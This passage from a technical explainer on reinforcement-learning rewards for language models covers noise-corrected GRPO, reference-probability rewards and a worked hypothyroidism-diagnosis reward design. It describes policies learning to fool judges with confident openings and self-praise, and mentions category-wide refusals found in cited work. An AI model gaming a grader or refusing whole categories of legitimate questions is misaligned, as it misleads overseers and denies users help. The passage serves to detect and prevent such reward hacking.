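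*Noise-corrected GRPO* also adjusts for estimated error rates. Corrections of this kind can't fix errors that the policy learns to trigger, because they apply the same average rate to every wrong answer. In the earlier group, the judge accepts both right answers and the three wrong ones with a confident opening, but rejects the other three. Here ρ⁺ is 50% and ρ⁻ is 0, so the backward correction gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected ones −1. The average reward for the six wrong answers is zero, as intended, but each confident one gets the same reward as a right answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains when errors depend on features of the response, and they recommend making the verifier itself harder to fool.

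### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

VeriFree and RLPR use no judge and are designed for questions that have a reference answer but no reliable rule for checking responses against it. The policy writes its reasoning, and the probability it then assigns to the reference answer provides the reward. A confident tone or a claim to have met every requirement raises the reward only if it makes the reference answer more probable.

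The method suits short answers best. If the policy gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.8, the reward is 0.8. If the reference is a 20-token explanation and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole explanation is only 0.12, even though the policy would have written something very similar. Averaging over the tokens reduces this problem, but a policy that would word a correct explanation differently still gets a lower reward. Because the reward is based on the probability the policy gives the reference, training also reinforces any mistake in the reference, as with answer matching.

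### A diagnosis with an explanation

Consider a set of training questions that each ask for a diagnosis and an explanation, with the correct diagnosis on file. One describes a patient who is tired, gains weight and feels cold, and whose blood test shows high thyroid-stimulating hormone and low free thyroxine. The reference diagnosis is primary hypothyroidism. Different parts of the answer call for different scorers:

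| Part of the answer | Scorer | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Rule that compares a separate answer field with a list of accepted names | A judge with the reference re-examines every rejection |
| Test results quoted in the explanation | Program that looks them up in the question | Allow for rounding and other units |
| Reasoning from findings to diagnosis | Judge with a rubric specific to the case | Negative criteria for invented findings, irrelevant material and self-praise |
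| Length | Program | Penalty only above a generous limit |

The judge that re-examines rejected diagnoses should decide only whether two names mean the same condition, for example whether "underactive thyroid" matches the reference diagnosis. It should not see the explanation, which could bias its decision.

If D is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and E is the explanation's score from 0 to 1, a simple reward is

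R = D × (0.5 + 0.5E)

A persuasive explanation of the wrong disease then receives a reward of zero. Suppose two of eight responses have the right diagnosis, and the judge scores their explanations 0.8 and 0.4. Their rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, and the group mean is 0.2. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.7 and +0.5 for the correct responses and −0.2 for the others, so the diagnosis affects the advantage much more than the judge's score does.

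This changes as the policy improves. Once all eight diagnoses are right, the rewards differ only in the explanation score, so any bias in the judge has its full effect. The developer should therefore watch the explanations most closely late in training, when diagnostic accuracy looks best.

A stronger judge from another company can grade a fixed set of new cases every 20 steps or so, as Yang and colleagues did. It should grade some of them without the rubric, since a judge using the rubric can miss problems the rubric leaves out. If its scores fall while the training reward rises, the developer should stop training and return to an earlier version of the policy. Average response length and the most common opening phrases are easy to track and can reveal habits that no single response shows.

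The developer should also record rejections and refusals separately for each group of diseases, because an overall refusal rate can hide category-wide refusals like those Yue and Vance found. Because judges can miss the same problems, clinicians should read a sample of responses from the latest version of the policy, including some that every judge scored highly.
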